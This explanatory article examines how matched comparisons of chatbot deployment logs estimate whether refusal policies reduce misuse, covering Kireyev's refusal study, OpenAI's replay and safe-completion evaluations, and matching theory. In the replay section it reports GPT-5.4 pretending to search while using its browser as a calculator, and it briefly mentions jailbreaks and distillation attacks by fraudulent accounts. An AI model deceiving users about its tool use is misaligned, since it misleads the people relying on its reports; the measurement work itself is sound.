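# Did a safety change reduce misuse? Matched comparisons of AI deployment logs and how far their estimates depend on the matching

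## The question, the logs and the idea of matching

Companies that run AI chatbots set refusal policies, which specify the requests a model should decline. A provider that tightens its policy hopes misuse will fall, and it can check using its logs of what users asked and what the model answered. Suppose a classifier marks 19 percent of accounts under the old policy as misusing the system and 15 percent under the new one. The measured rate is four percentage points lower, but it is harder to tell how much of that difference the policy caused, because the two sets of accounts may have differed from the start.

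A common approach is a matched comparison. The analyst tries to pair each account under the new rule with a similar account under the old rule, then compares how often the two groups misuse the system. There are usually many ways to pair the accounts, and many of them pass the standard checks equally well but can lead to different estimates.

Providers already publish claims that warrant this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by "distillers" by around 90 to 99 percent. Distillers are developers who train their own models on another company's outputs, in this case without permission. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quoted the company as saying the amount was "10 to 100 times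 lower than it was before". Changes in the user base could explain a fall of four points, but it is hard to see them causing one this large.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an updated model gave undesired answers 65 to 80 percent less often across several mental-health topics. That figure measures the model's answers, not how users behaved. OpenAI also warned that its estimates of how common such conversations are could change substantially as its methods matured and its users' behaviour shifted. This warning matters more for rare behaviour, because small changes in measurement then shift the estimate considerably. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

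### What a log holds

A provider's log typically records an account identifier, the time, the user's prompt, the model's response and the model version. It also has a misuse flag, which marks a conversation or an account as misuse or not.

The flag usually comes from another piece of software. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Anthropic. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for the model to assess the conversation it has just had. The model returns a verdict: whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should review it, whether the model refused, and a sentence of explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A misuse flag is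 therefore an imperfect measure, though for now it can stand in for misuse itself.

Outside researchers have less detailed records. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a public collection of conversations with 25 models, gathered on one website between April and August 2023. It includes the output of OpenAI's moderation tool for every message. As Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW*, it has no timestamps for individual conversations and no user identifiers. Researchers therefore can't use it to follow a user from an old policy to a new one.

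*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is closer to what a provider has. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT in return for the transcripts, which they released with a scrambled ("hashed") version of each user's internet address, the country and state, and some browser information. They had to join single exchanges into conversations by comparing conversation history, addresses and browser details, and they loosened the requirement that addresses match because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation.

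A hashed address is a poor substitute for an account. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used a later and larger version of the WildChat data and dropped 3,099 addresses to remove shared networks. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations. That left about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or roughly 1.4 per address, which is very little history to match on. A provider with real accounts can check whether a user had a flag last year, but this is impossible for most of the people in a public log.

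### Why the raw comparison misleads

AI companies often introduce safety rules region by region. In January 2026, according to DW, X announced that it would block its chatbot Grok from producing images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The same month, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT, with extra safeguards for accounts that seem to belong to minors. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) noted that the European Union would get it some weeks later, which OpenAI attributed to "regional requirements" in *Our approach to age prediction*. Neither company chose at random which users came under the new rule. Those users lived in different places from the users under the old rule, and may already have used the system differently.

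In an invented example, a provider introduces a stricter refusal policy in some regions first, for its own reasons, and later pulls 300 accounts from its logs. The 100 accounts under the new policy are the policy group, and the 200 still under the old policy are the comparison group. The provider knows whether each account had a misuse flag before the change and whether it has misused the system since.

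| Account history | Policy group: accounts | Policy group: misuse | Comparison group: accounts | Comparison group: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously flagged | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Never flagged | 60 | 3 (5%) | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 15 (15%) | 200 | 38 (19%) |

The raw difference is 15 minus 19, or −4 points. But 40 percent of the policy group had an earlier flag, against 30 percent of the comparison group, and under the old rule an account with an earlier flag was four times as likely to misuse the system as one without. The policy group would therefore have had a higher misuse rate than the comparison group if nothing had changed, so the raw difference understates the policy's benefit.

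The error can just as easily exaggerate an effect. Kireyev studied whether users who meet a refusal are more likely to abandon the conversation. In the raw figures for one model, Koala-13b, refused users continued 21 percentage points less often than other users. Adjusting for what users had asked reduced the gap to 3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The model mostly refused risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever answer they get. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which software sends harder questions to the larger model, so a plain average over the logs can make that model look worse.

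Comparing everyone before the change with everyone after it would replace the regional difference with a difference in time. In the WildChat data, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found large spikes in daily conversations and in new addresses late in the period. If a policy had changed just before one of those spikes, the "after" group would have consisted largely of newcomers.

### What it means for the policy to have caused the fall

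Estimating the policy's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policy. Statisticians describe this comparison using potential outcomes. Each account has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). Y(1) is 1 if the account would misuse the system under the new rule and 0 if it would not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for the old rule. The log records only one of them for each account. For an account in the policy group, it records Y(1), and Y(0) can never be observed.

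Write Z = 1 for accounts in the policy group and Z = 0 for the comparison group. The quantity the provider wants is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1],

the average difference between the two outcomes among accounts that actually came under the new rule. The textbook name is the average treatment effect on the treated; here it will be the effect on the policy group. In words, it is the misuse rate in the policy group minus the rate the same accounts would have had under the old rule. An average over every account on the platform would be a different quantity, and Keele and Grieve (2025), in *So Many Choices*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, stress that the choice between the two depends on what someone wants to know. A provider asking whether its rollout has worked so far wants the effect on the policy group.

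The log records a misuse rate of 15 percent for the policy group with the safety change in place. The rate that group would have had without the change has to be estimated from the comparison group, which requires assumptions.

The most demanding of these assumptions is no unmeasured confounding. Among accounts with the same recorded characteristics, which ones came under the new rule must be unrelated to how much they would have misused the system. In the example, the only recorded characteristic is the earlier flag, so the provider has to believe that a previously flagged account in an early region would, under the old rule, have behaved like a previously flagged account anywhere else. No calculation on the log can confirm this. If the provider picked the early regions because a fraud ring was active there, the assumption is false, but the table looks the same.

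Overlap is the condition that every kind of account could have been under either rule. Estimating the effect on the policy group requires only that every kind of account in that group also appears in the comparison group. Kireyev found too little overlap for the model Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68 percent of the risky prompts it received, and refused many of them so predictably that there were too few answered prompts to compare them with. He left that model out of his main results.

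The invented example also has a problem with overlap. Region completely determines which rule an account is under, so if the analyst matches on region, overlap fails, since no account in an early region was still under the old rule. The analyst has to leave region out and assume that it makes no difference to misuse once the earlier flag is accounted for. That is a strong assumption to make with a single yes-or-no characteristic, and a real provider would want a much richer account history before trying it.

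Non-interference means that one account's misuse does not depend on which rule another account is under. People who run many accounts can easily violate this condition. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three AI laboratories. If an operation like that has accounts in both groups and the new policy starts to block some of them, the operator can move the work to the accounts still under the old rule. Misuse then falls in the policy group and rises in the comparison group, so the policy looks more effective than it is, even though total misuse may not have changed. Kireyev notes a milder form of the problem, in which the same user appears in many conversations, and adds that the usual correction for repeated users fixes the margin of error but does not address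 interference.

Alongside non-interference, Keele and Grieve require that the treatment have only one version. A provider that keeps adjusting its new policy during the rollout is applying several treatments under one label.

Grant all of this and the missing rate follows in two steps. Within each kind of account, the comparison group's misuse rate stands in for what the policy group would have done under the old rule: 40 percent for previously flagged accounts and 10 percent for the rest. Then the analyst averages those rates using the policy group's mix of accounts, which is 40 percent previously flagged and 60 percent never flagged:

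0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 16% + 6% = 22%.

The estimated effect on the policy group is 15 minus 22, or −7 points. Averaging the differences in the two rows gives the same result. The policy group is 10 points lower among previously flagged accounts and 5 points lower among the others, and 0.4 × 10 plus 0.6 × 5 is 7. The estimated reduction is nearly double the 4 points in the raw comparison, only because the two rows are weighted differently.

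With unlimited data, these assumptions would fix the effect at a single value, making it "point-identified". According to Frauen and colleagues, the test is whether the data and openly stated assumptions together determine the effect uniquely. They add that when the assumptions are implausible, the data do not support the conclusion.

### Matching

Reweighting was simple in the example because there were only two kinds of account. A real log has hundreds of characteristics, many of them continuous, and almost no two accounts agree on all of them. Matching is one way to handle this. The analyst computes how far apart each policy-group account is from each candidate in the comparison group, and then an algorithm assigns partners. Early methods made pairs as they searched through the distances, while later ones look for the assignment with the smallest total distance. Analysts have many methods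 to choose from, and Keele and Grieve list nine varieties of matching alone, before turning to the alternatives.

Matching is appealing partly because the result is easy to inspect. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, 2023) describes a simulated study of a health insurance plan with 100 people enrolled and 200 not, the same group sizes as in the example here. Enrolled people spent about $5,000 less on health care, but they were also much poorer, with an average income of $27,200 against $44,400. An ordinary linear regression estimated that the plan increased spending by $147, partly because it gave a large negative weight to one person with an income of $264,000. Matching avoids such weights because everyone in the matched sample counts once. Matching each enrolled person with a similar person outside the plan gave an estimated saving of $1,124.

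An analyst can keep pairs close by setting a caliper, the largest difference permitted within a pair. One of Kireyev's designs allowed two conversations to be paired only if their moderation scores, which are machine ratings of how risky a prompt is, differed by at most 0.1. A stricter design lowered that limit to 0.01 and also required the two prompts to be similar in wording and meaning. For the model Vicuna-13b, the stricter design produced only 61 pairs from the 537 refused conversations in the risky pool. When a caliper excludes members of the policy group, the estimate applies only to the members that were matched, which may not be typical of the group.

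After matching, the analyst checks balance, meaning how similar the two groups now are on the recorded characteristics. The usual yardstick is the standardised mean difference. For one characteristic it is

|mean in policy group − mean in comparison group| ÷ √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups. Dividing by the spread puts age, message counts and past flags on one scale. Keele and Grieve cite a rule of thumb that the figure should be below 0.20 and preferably below 0.10. In the hospital data they reanalyse, patients who received a heart catheter differed from those who did not by 0.50 on a score of how ill they were, which is far outside it.

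For the earlier flag in the invented example, the means are 0.40 and 0.30, which gives a standardised difference of 0.21. The unmatched groups therefore only just fail the lenient version of the rule, yet the imbalance was enough to move the estimate from −7 to −4. A threshold on balance is a convention. The amount by which a given imbalance distorts the estimate depends on how strongly the characteristic predicts misuse, which the standardised difference does not measure.

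### Many perfect matchings

Suppose the analyst matches the example one to one, using each comparison account at most once. The policy group has 40 previously flagged accounts and 60 never flagged, so the analyst needs 40 of the 60 previously flagged comparison accounts and 60 of the 140 never flagged, which leaves 100 comparison accounts unused. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to choose these accounts, and under every one of them the matched groups have exactly the same mix, the standardised difference is zero, and each pair agrees on everything recorded.

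These matched sets do not all contain the same number of misusers. Replacing one comparison account that misused the system with another from the same row that did not leaves the balance unchanged but moves the estimate by one point. An analyst who drew 16 misusers from the first row and 6 from the second would get −7, the same as by reweighting, but would have no reason from the log to prefer that draw, and other draws can give noticeably different estimates. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta's simulated study includes a mild example, in which a second matching method that also balanced the groups well estimated the saving at $999 instead of $1,124.

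Analysts have responded to this in three ways. Some report a single estimate, such as the −7 from reweighting, with a margin of error for chance. Others report the matching range, which runs from the lowest to the highest estimate obtainable from any matching that meets the stated balance criteria. Still others replace the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with weaker, stated assumptions and report identification bounds, which are the smallest and largest effects consistent with those assumptions and the data.

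## What matched studies of chatbot logs have done

The invented example compares accounts that already have the new rule with accounts that don't have it yet. Published work on chatbot logs has mostly used other comparisons, which address somewhat different questions.

### Three comparisons a log allows

A before-and-after comparison measures how misuse differs between the weeks before a policy change and the weeks after it. To treat the difference as the policy's effect, the provider has to assume that misuse would otherwise have stayed level, at least among accounts or prompts that look alike in the log. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those weeks, such as a revised classifier or a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) spreading online.

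Chatbot usage can change a lot without any change in the rules. Kireyev tracked one fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo in a risky subset of the WildChat data. The model refused 8.4 percent of conversations in November 2023 and 25.4 percent in March 2024. Since the version stayed the same, the rise probably occurred because people were asking for different things. But it would have looked like strong evidence of a policy change to an analyst who believed that OpenAI had tightened its refusals in January.

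OpenAI's traffic also drifts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of undesired model behaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use, across GPT-5-series releases. The median variation while a single model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes between models were larger only among the biggest swings. They caution that OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users did not cause all of the variation.

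A rollout comparison avoids most of this problem because it compares accounts that got the change early with accounts that got it late over the same weeks, so a new jailbreak or a school holiday affects both groups. Like the worked example, it still assumes no unmeasured confounding and no interference between accounts. A provider can partly test for confounding by checking whether the matched groups behaved alike in an earlier month that it did not use for matching.

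The same-prompt comparison relies on randomness in the model's responses. A chatbot generates text partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. In one of Kireyev's pools, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4-Turbo refused nine times and complied once. At the start of a conversation the model had little information beyond the prompt, so its decision could hardly depend on the user except through the prompt's wording. The comparison assumes that, among people who send the same prompt, chance determines who is refused. This is plausible for exact duplicates but less so for prompts that are merely similar.

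### One refusal or a whole policy

The same-prompt comparison has the most believable assumption of the three. But both conversations in a pair took place under the same refusal policy, so the difference between them is the effect of one refusal, which is not what the provider in the example wants to know.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out this distinction for political scientists who use chatbots in experiments. They define a conversational policy as a sequence of rules, π = (π₀, π₁, …, π_T), that governs the chatbot's reply at each turn. The effect of switching from one policy to another and the effect of a single message within a conversation are separate quantities that need separate assumptions. In their example, an experimenter assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down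 and the troll makes it worse, so one policy produces two very different conversations.

A refusal policy affects users in ways that a single refusal cannot. It also applies to later turns, and people who learn that a model has become stricter may reword their requests in advance or take them elsewhere. The same-prompt comparison is limited to prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. If a new policy moves a whole class of requests from "always answer" to "always refuse", that class will provide no pairs to compare, even though those requests may be the reason for the policy.

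Even a rough estimate of a policy's effect from the effect of each refusal requires further assumptions. If a stricter policy refused an additional 10 percent of risky conversations, and each refusal lowered the chance that the user carried on by 13 percentage points, the share of users carrying on would fall by 0.10 × 13 = 1.3 points across all risky conversations. This holds only if the newly refused prompts resemble those the model previously refused some of the time, and if the policy changes nothing but the number of opening refusals. Neither condition seems likely for a serious change of policy.

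### Matching on text

Exact duplicate prompts are rare, so a same-prompt study needs a measure of how similar two prompts are. Researchers who combine causal inference with text usually either study the effect of the wording or control for differences in it. Kireyev controls for them, using two measures of similarity.

One is the prompt's moderation score. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 of them here) that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

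cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Kireyev's stricter matching design requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while the looser one uses the moderation score alone.

The stricter design produced a very good match between two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot. Both opened with exactly the same request, for a rather violent speech of the kind gangsters give their younger brothers. Vicuna refused the request in one conversation, and the user left. In the other, it answered and the user wrote back.

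The looser design paired a request for "a python code to destroy world" with an exam question about pressure on the facial nerve. Both had a moderation score of about 0.012, but their cosine similarity was only 0.28. A medical student revising for an exam and a person provoking a chatbot have different reasons to keep typing, and the estimated effect of the refusal includes that difference. The design also matched the same exam question to a jailbreak prompt.

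Many pairs fall between these extremes. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.90 used the same fill-in-the-blank template, one asking for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours and the other for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. Vicuna refused the milder one. That looks like chance, but the embedding may also miss features of a prompt that affect the model's response. Kireyev names stylistic features and phrases typical of jailbreaks as candidates. If the people who use those phrases are also unusually persistent, matching on the embedding will not remove that difference.

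The public logs have other gaps. Visitors to the LMSYS site could adjust how random the model's answers were, but the log does not record the setting. The label "Vicuna-13b" covers versions 1.1 to 1.3, and the log does not record when the site switched between them. By contrast, nearly every conversation in each WildChat pool used the same model version and randomness setting.

A provider could avoid much of the text matching by recording more data. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes logging at least one answer that the model could have given but did not, together with its probability relative to the answer the user saw. Where those probabilities are unavailable, the analyst can send the same prompt to the model several more times and count how often it refuses. Both approaches get the chance of a refusal from the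 model itself, so the analyst does not have to infer it from similar prompts. Athey, Imbens and Ji show that this identifies an effect even when unrecorded traits of the user influence both the prompt and the outcome. However, it is only the effect of one answer, and it applies to refusals as the model actually writes them, including their tone and length. The method also needs access to the old model, which providers keep for many versions but not all.

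### What happened after a refusal

Kireyev applied the same-prompt idea to 15 models. He analysed each model separately in each pool of conversations, which gave 19 model-and-pool combinations that he calls cells. Nine cells came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, three from ordinary WildChat traffic, and seven from a WildChat sample he deliberately filled with risky prompts. Together they held 354,127 conversations. A language model judged whether each first answer was a refusal, and he kept only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01. The outcome was whether the user sent another message.

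This outcome measures re-engagement, not misuse. Someone who left after a refusal may have been planning a crime or writing fiction about one, and many of those who stayed asked for the same thing again. A negative number means only that refusals made people more likely to stop.

Thirteen cells were precise enough for the main results. Each needed at least 500 refused conversations, enough comparable conversations after weighting, and a 95 percent interval no more than 12 points wide, calculated as if all conversations were independent. The published intervals allow for related conversations, and some are wider.

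Kireyev estimated the effect in four ways. His main method, called doubly robust estimation, uses every conversation in the cell and combines a model of who gets refused with a model of who carries on. A trimmed version drops prompts whose estimated chance of refusal is below 10 or above 90 percent. The other two methods are the stricter and looser matching designs. All figures are in percentage points.

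| Model and pool | Main estimate (95% interval) | Trimmed | Matched on text and score | Matched on score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −14.8 | −30.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −14.4 | −11.9 | −15.3 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −10.4 | −12.8 | −32.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −10.8 | −3.8 | −18.9 |
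| GPT-4o (WildChat, ordinary) | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −7.0 | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −10.0 | −1.6 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −4.8 | −6.2 | −14.1 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −3.5 | −10.6 | −16.0 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −3.8 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, ordinary) | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | +0.3 | −1.5 | −13.1 |
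| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.2 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama-13b, no chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +0.1 | +1.5 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +9.5 | +7.0 | +6.1 |

In seven cells, the main estimate is negative and its interval excludes zero. These estimates range from −17.4 points for the original GPT-4 to −2.9 for GPT-4o on risky traffic. In the other six cells, the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

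With the same version of GPT-4o, each refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users. A provider therefore should not apply a figure from a public log to its own customers, even for an identical model.

### Why the four estimates disagree

Kireyev says his methods agree closely. The median gap from the main estimate is 1.0 point for the trimmed version, 1.2 for matching on text and score, and 4.4 for matching on score alone. But the largest gap is 13.2 points for matching on text and score (with the original GPT-4) and 21.0 for matching on score alone (with Vicuna-33b).

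He says that matching on score alone produces pairs like the Python request and the facial-nerve question, so the estimate includes departures that the prompts would have produced without a refusal. The table supports this, since the score-only estimate is more negative than the main one in 11 of the 13 cells. Matching on text as well, he says, avoids such pairs but discards most of the data. For the original GPT-4 it found 330 pairs, from a pool with 884 refused conversations, so its estimate of −30.6 describes the kind of prompt that people send in near-identical copies, while the main estimate describes all the refused conversations.

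Both explanations are reasonable, but the median of 1.2 points understates how much the estimates vary between methods. In four of the 13 cells, the estimate from matching on text and score differs from the main one by more than five points. For Vicuna-13b, the four methods give estimates of −1.6, −7.1, −10.0 and −19.2 percentage points. A company that had planned only one of these analyses could have reported anything from no detectable effect to a 19-point drop in the share of refused users who carried on.

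The −1.6 estimate for Vicuna-13b is also fragile. It comes from 61 pairs, where one conversation is 1.6 percent, so it reflects one more reply among the answered users than among the refused ones. Replacing one matched partner with another who had a different outcome could erase the estimate or double it.

Changing the matching rule also changes the estimates for the larger cells. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, matching on text and score gave −11.9. The estimate was reassuringly similar when the rule required both conversations to come from the same month (−11.6) or required almost word-for-word copies (−11.7). Forbidding pairs from the same internet address gave −27.6. Kireyev warns against comparing this figure directly with the others, because most of the original pairs had come from a single address and the replacement pairs were less alike in wording. Still, all of these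 rules match each refused prompt to a similar answered one, and their estimates range from about −12 to −28.

The estimates also depend on which judge labels the refusals. The main judge and a second one, WildGuard, agreed on 89 percent of first answers. When Kireyev used WildGuard's labels alone, the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 and its interval included zero. The estimates for the three GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo versions shrank by 1.6 to 3.6 points but stayed clearly negative.

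Each of these comparisons changes the closeness rule, the label, or the set of conversations the estimate describes. None shows how far the estimate could move if only the choice of partners changed. Kireyev computes one set of pairs for each rule and does not search over the other sets that would satisfy it equally well. His data plainly contain such sets. In the cartoon example, nine refused conversations share one answered twin. If each answered conversation can be used only once, the prompts do not determine which of the nine should be paired with it.

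### What laboratories have measured in their own traffic

OpenAI has published several comparisons that use production data. In most of them, it avoided the matching problem by collecting real prompts and having both the old and the new model answer every one.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used this approach to evaluate a change in how OpenAI trains models for safety. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request looked malicious and then to comply or refuse. Under the new method, the model earns a reward of

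r = h × s,

where h is how helpful its answer is and s is how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe partial answer can earn more than a bare refusal.

The team drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Two production models, the older o3 and the newer GPT-5 Thinking, wrote four new answers to each prompt, and an automatic grader marked them. Both models answered the same prompts, so the comparison needed no adjustment for differences in prompts. But the models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, and matching prompts cannot remove those differences. The team therefore trained a second pair of models that differed only in the safety method.

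GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and judged 90 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85 percent of o3's. In the controlled pair, they judged 90 percent safe with the new method and 87 percent without it. The smaller gap in the controlled pair suggests that some of the improvement between the production models came from things other than the safety method, though the two gaps differ by only two points, which is weak evidence.

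Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models may well have given unsafe answers to different prompts, so this comparison lacks the exact matching that makes the other results convincing.

The study provides good evidence that the new model gives safer answers to prompts sent to the old model. But no user saw these regenerated answers, so the study cannot measure whether people then tried to misuse the system less.

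Williams and colleagues extended the replay method and compared its predictions with what happened after release. They took about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, kept each one up to the user's latest message, and had a new model write the next reply. For behaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Some of the predicted rates were far off. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

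To find the source of such errors, they separated the effect of the replay setup from the effect of changes in what users were saying, which a before-and-after comparison mixes together. Here r(X → Y) is the rate of some behaviour when model X answers conversations taken from model Y's time in service. Comparing r(5.4 → 5.4) with GPT-5.4's real rate keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so any gap must come from the replay setup. Comparing r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4) keeps the model and the setup the same, so the gap comes from changes in what users were saying. The replay setup caused most of the very large errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

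In a before-and-after comparison, that 2.5 means the rate in the worst of the 20 categories could rise or fall by a factor of about 2.5 between two releases because the conversations changed, even if the model did not. A replay removes this effect by using the same conversations, but it also removes any change the new model causes in its users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, lists users adapting to a new model's abilities among the sources of error.

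OpenAI now uses replays in its release documents. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated from GPT-5.4 conversations that about 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's turns would be flagged as potential breaches of the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. It also warned of "significant biases" in some estimates, because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations did not always reproduce GPT-5.4's real rates.

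The October 2025 figures on mental health, which show falls of 65 to 80 percent in undesired answers, are closer to a plain before-and-after comparison. OpenAI measured the falls in recent production traffic, relative to the GPT-5 version of 15 August, and described no adjustment for changes in who was using ChatGPT or what they were discussing. The company also added other safeguards during the period covered by the 65 percent fall for conversations about suicide and self-harm, so that figure reflects the combined effect of all the changes. A 65 percent fall is a reduction by a factor of 2.9, not far above the factor of 2.5 that a shift in conversations produced in the replay study. The categories and releases were different, so the replay figure can't be used to correct the October one, but a reader would want to see the October comparison repeated on replayed conversations before crediting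 all of the improvement to the model.

The estimated reduction also depends on the choice of prompts here. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the share of answers that failed OpenAI's standard fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. In production traffic, the estimated reduction was 65 percent. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reductions were 94 percent on the difficult set and about 80 percent in traffic. For self-harm, they were 61 percent on the difficult set and 65 percent in traffic.

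These OpenAI figures all describe what models wrote, and none comes from pairing accounts under a new rule with similar accounts under an old one. Anthropic's distillation figure is about misuse by users, but it too is a before-and-after figure.

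## The case for a single estimate

Kireyev reports one main estimate for each model, and a provider reviewing its new refusal policy would probably want one too. But in the worked example, an analyst can choose from more than 10⁵⁵ perfectly balanced matchings, so reporting the result of only one needs some justification. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, statisticians who developed much of the theory of matching, would have the analyst choose the matching before seeing any outcomes and then accept the result. Other statisticians avoid choosing pairs by weighting all the comparison accounts so that the comparison group resembles the policy group.

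### Choosing the matching blind

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment before anyone has an outcome, so they can't adjust the comparison until it gives the answer they want. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, argues that observational studies should copy this. The analyst removes the outcomes from the data, does all the matching and balance checking, and restores the outcomes only when the design is final. Rubin considers this "absolutely critical for objectivity", and admits that most of his work on matching before the mid-1990s did not emphasise it.

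A provider could give the analyst a file with each account's history up to the policy change and none of the later misuse flags. The analyst can then try as many matchings as they like and keep the best balanced one. An analyst who could see the flags could be tempted to keep swapping equally well-matched comparison accounts until the policy looked good.

Rubin also wants the analyst to establish who decided which units got the treatment and what those people knew at the time. He finds it remarkable how many published studies don't report this. A provider has an advantage here because it chose the early regions itself and can ask the people involved. If they relied on something important that the log doesn't record, Rubin would usually advise looking for other data, which a provider that has already announced its policy may find hard to accept.

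Blinding is also difficult to do properly inside a company, where the analyst may well have seen a misuse dashboard before starting. Even when done properly, it only prevents analysts from choosing a matching for the result it gives. Two honest analysts, both working blind, could still choose different matchings and get different estimates.

### Which matching to fix

The blind analyst needs a rule for picking one matching. Optimal matching makes the pairs as close as possible. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between policy account i and comparison account j, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the two form a pair and 0 if they don't. The algorithm pairs every policy account, uses each comparison account at most once, and minimises the total distance

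Σ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ.

Close pairs usually produce similar groups, but nothing in that formula guarantees it. Zubizarreta, Paredes and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study*, developed an alternative called cardinality matching, which starts from the balance limits. The analyst chooses a limit bₖ for each characteristic xₖ, and the algorithm finds the largest matching that respects all of them:

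maximise Σ aᵢⱼ, subject to |Σ aᵢⱼ (xₖᵢ − xₖⱼ)| ≤ bₖ Σ aᵢⱼ for every k.

If bₖ is zero for a yes-or-no characteristic such as an earlier flag, both groups must contain the same number of flagged accounts. A flagged account can still have an unflagged partner, because the limits apply to the groups as a whole.

Their study compared Chilean students who moved from state primary schools to not-for-profit private secondary schools with students who moved to for-profit ones. The algorithm matched all 1,907 of the not-for-profit students. Each matched group had 855 boys and 1,052 girls, and the groups agreed exactly on area of the city, household income bracket and parents' education. They differed by at most 0.06 standard deviations on everything else. Coarsened exact matching is a popular method that sorts every characteristic into bins and pairs only students who share all their bins. With its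 default settings, it found only three pairs.

Two years later, the not-for-profit students scored 17.5 points higher on average. The researchers then re-paired the same students by their earlier test scores alone. The standard deviation of the differences within pairs fell from 105.5 to 90.9, but the average difference stayed at 17.5, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. So the estimate depends on which comparison accounts an analyst includes, not on how the analyst pairs them.

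Zubizarreta and colleagues recognise that there may be several, "perhaps many", equally large and equally balanced matchings, each with different individuals. They suggest using the one with the smallest total distance. In the Chilean data, this matching led to virtually the same conclusions as their original one, which is reassuring, although they compared only two matchings.

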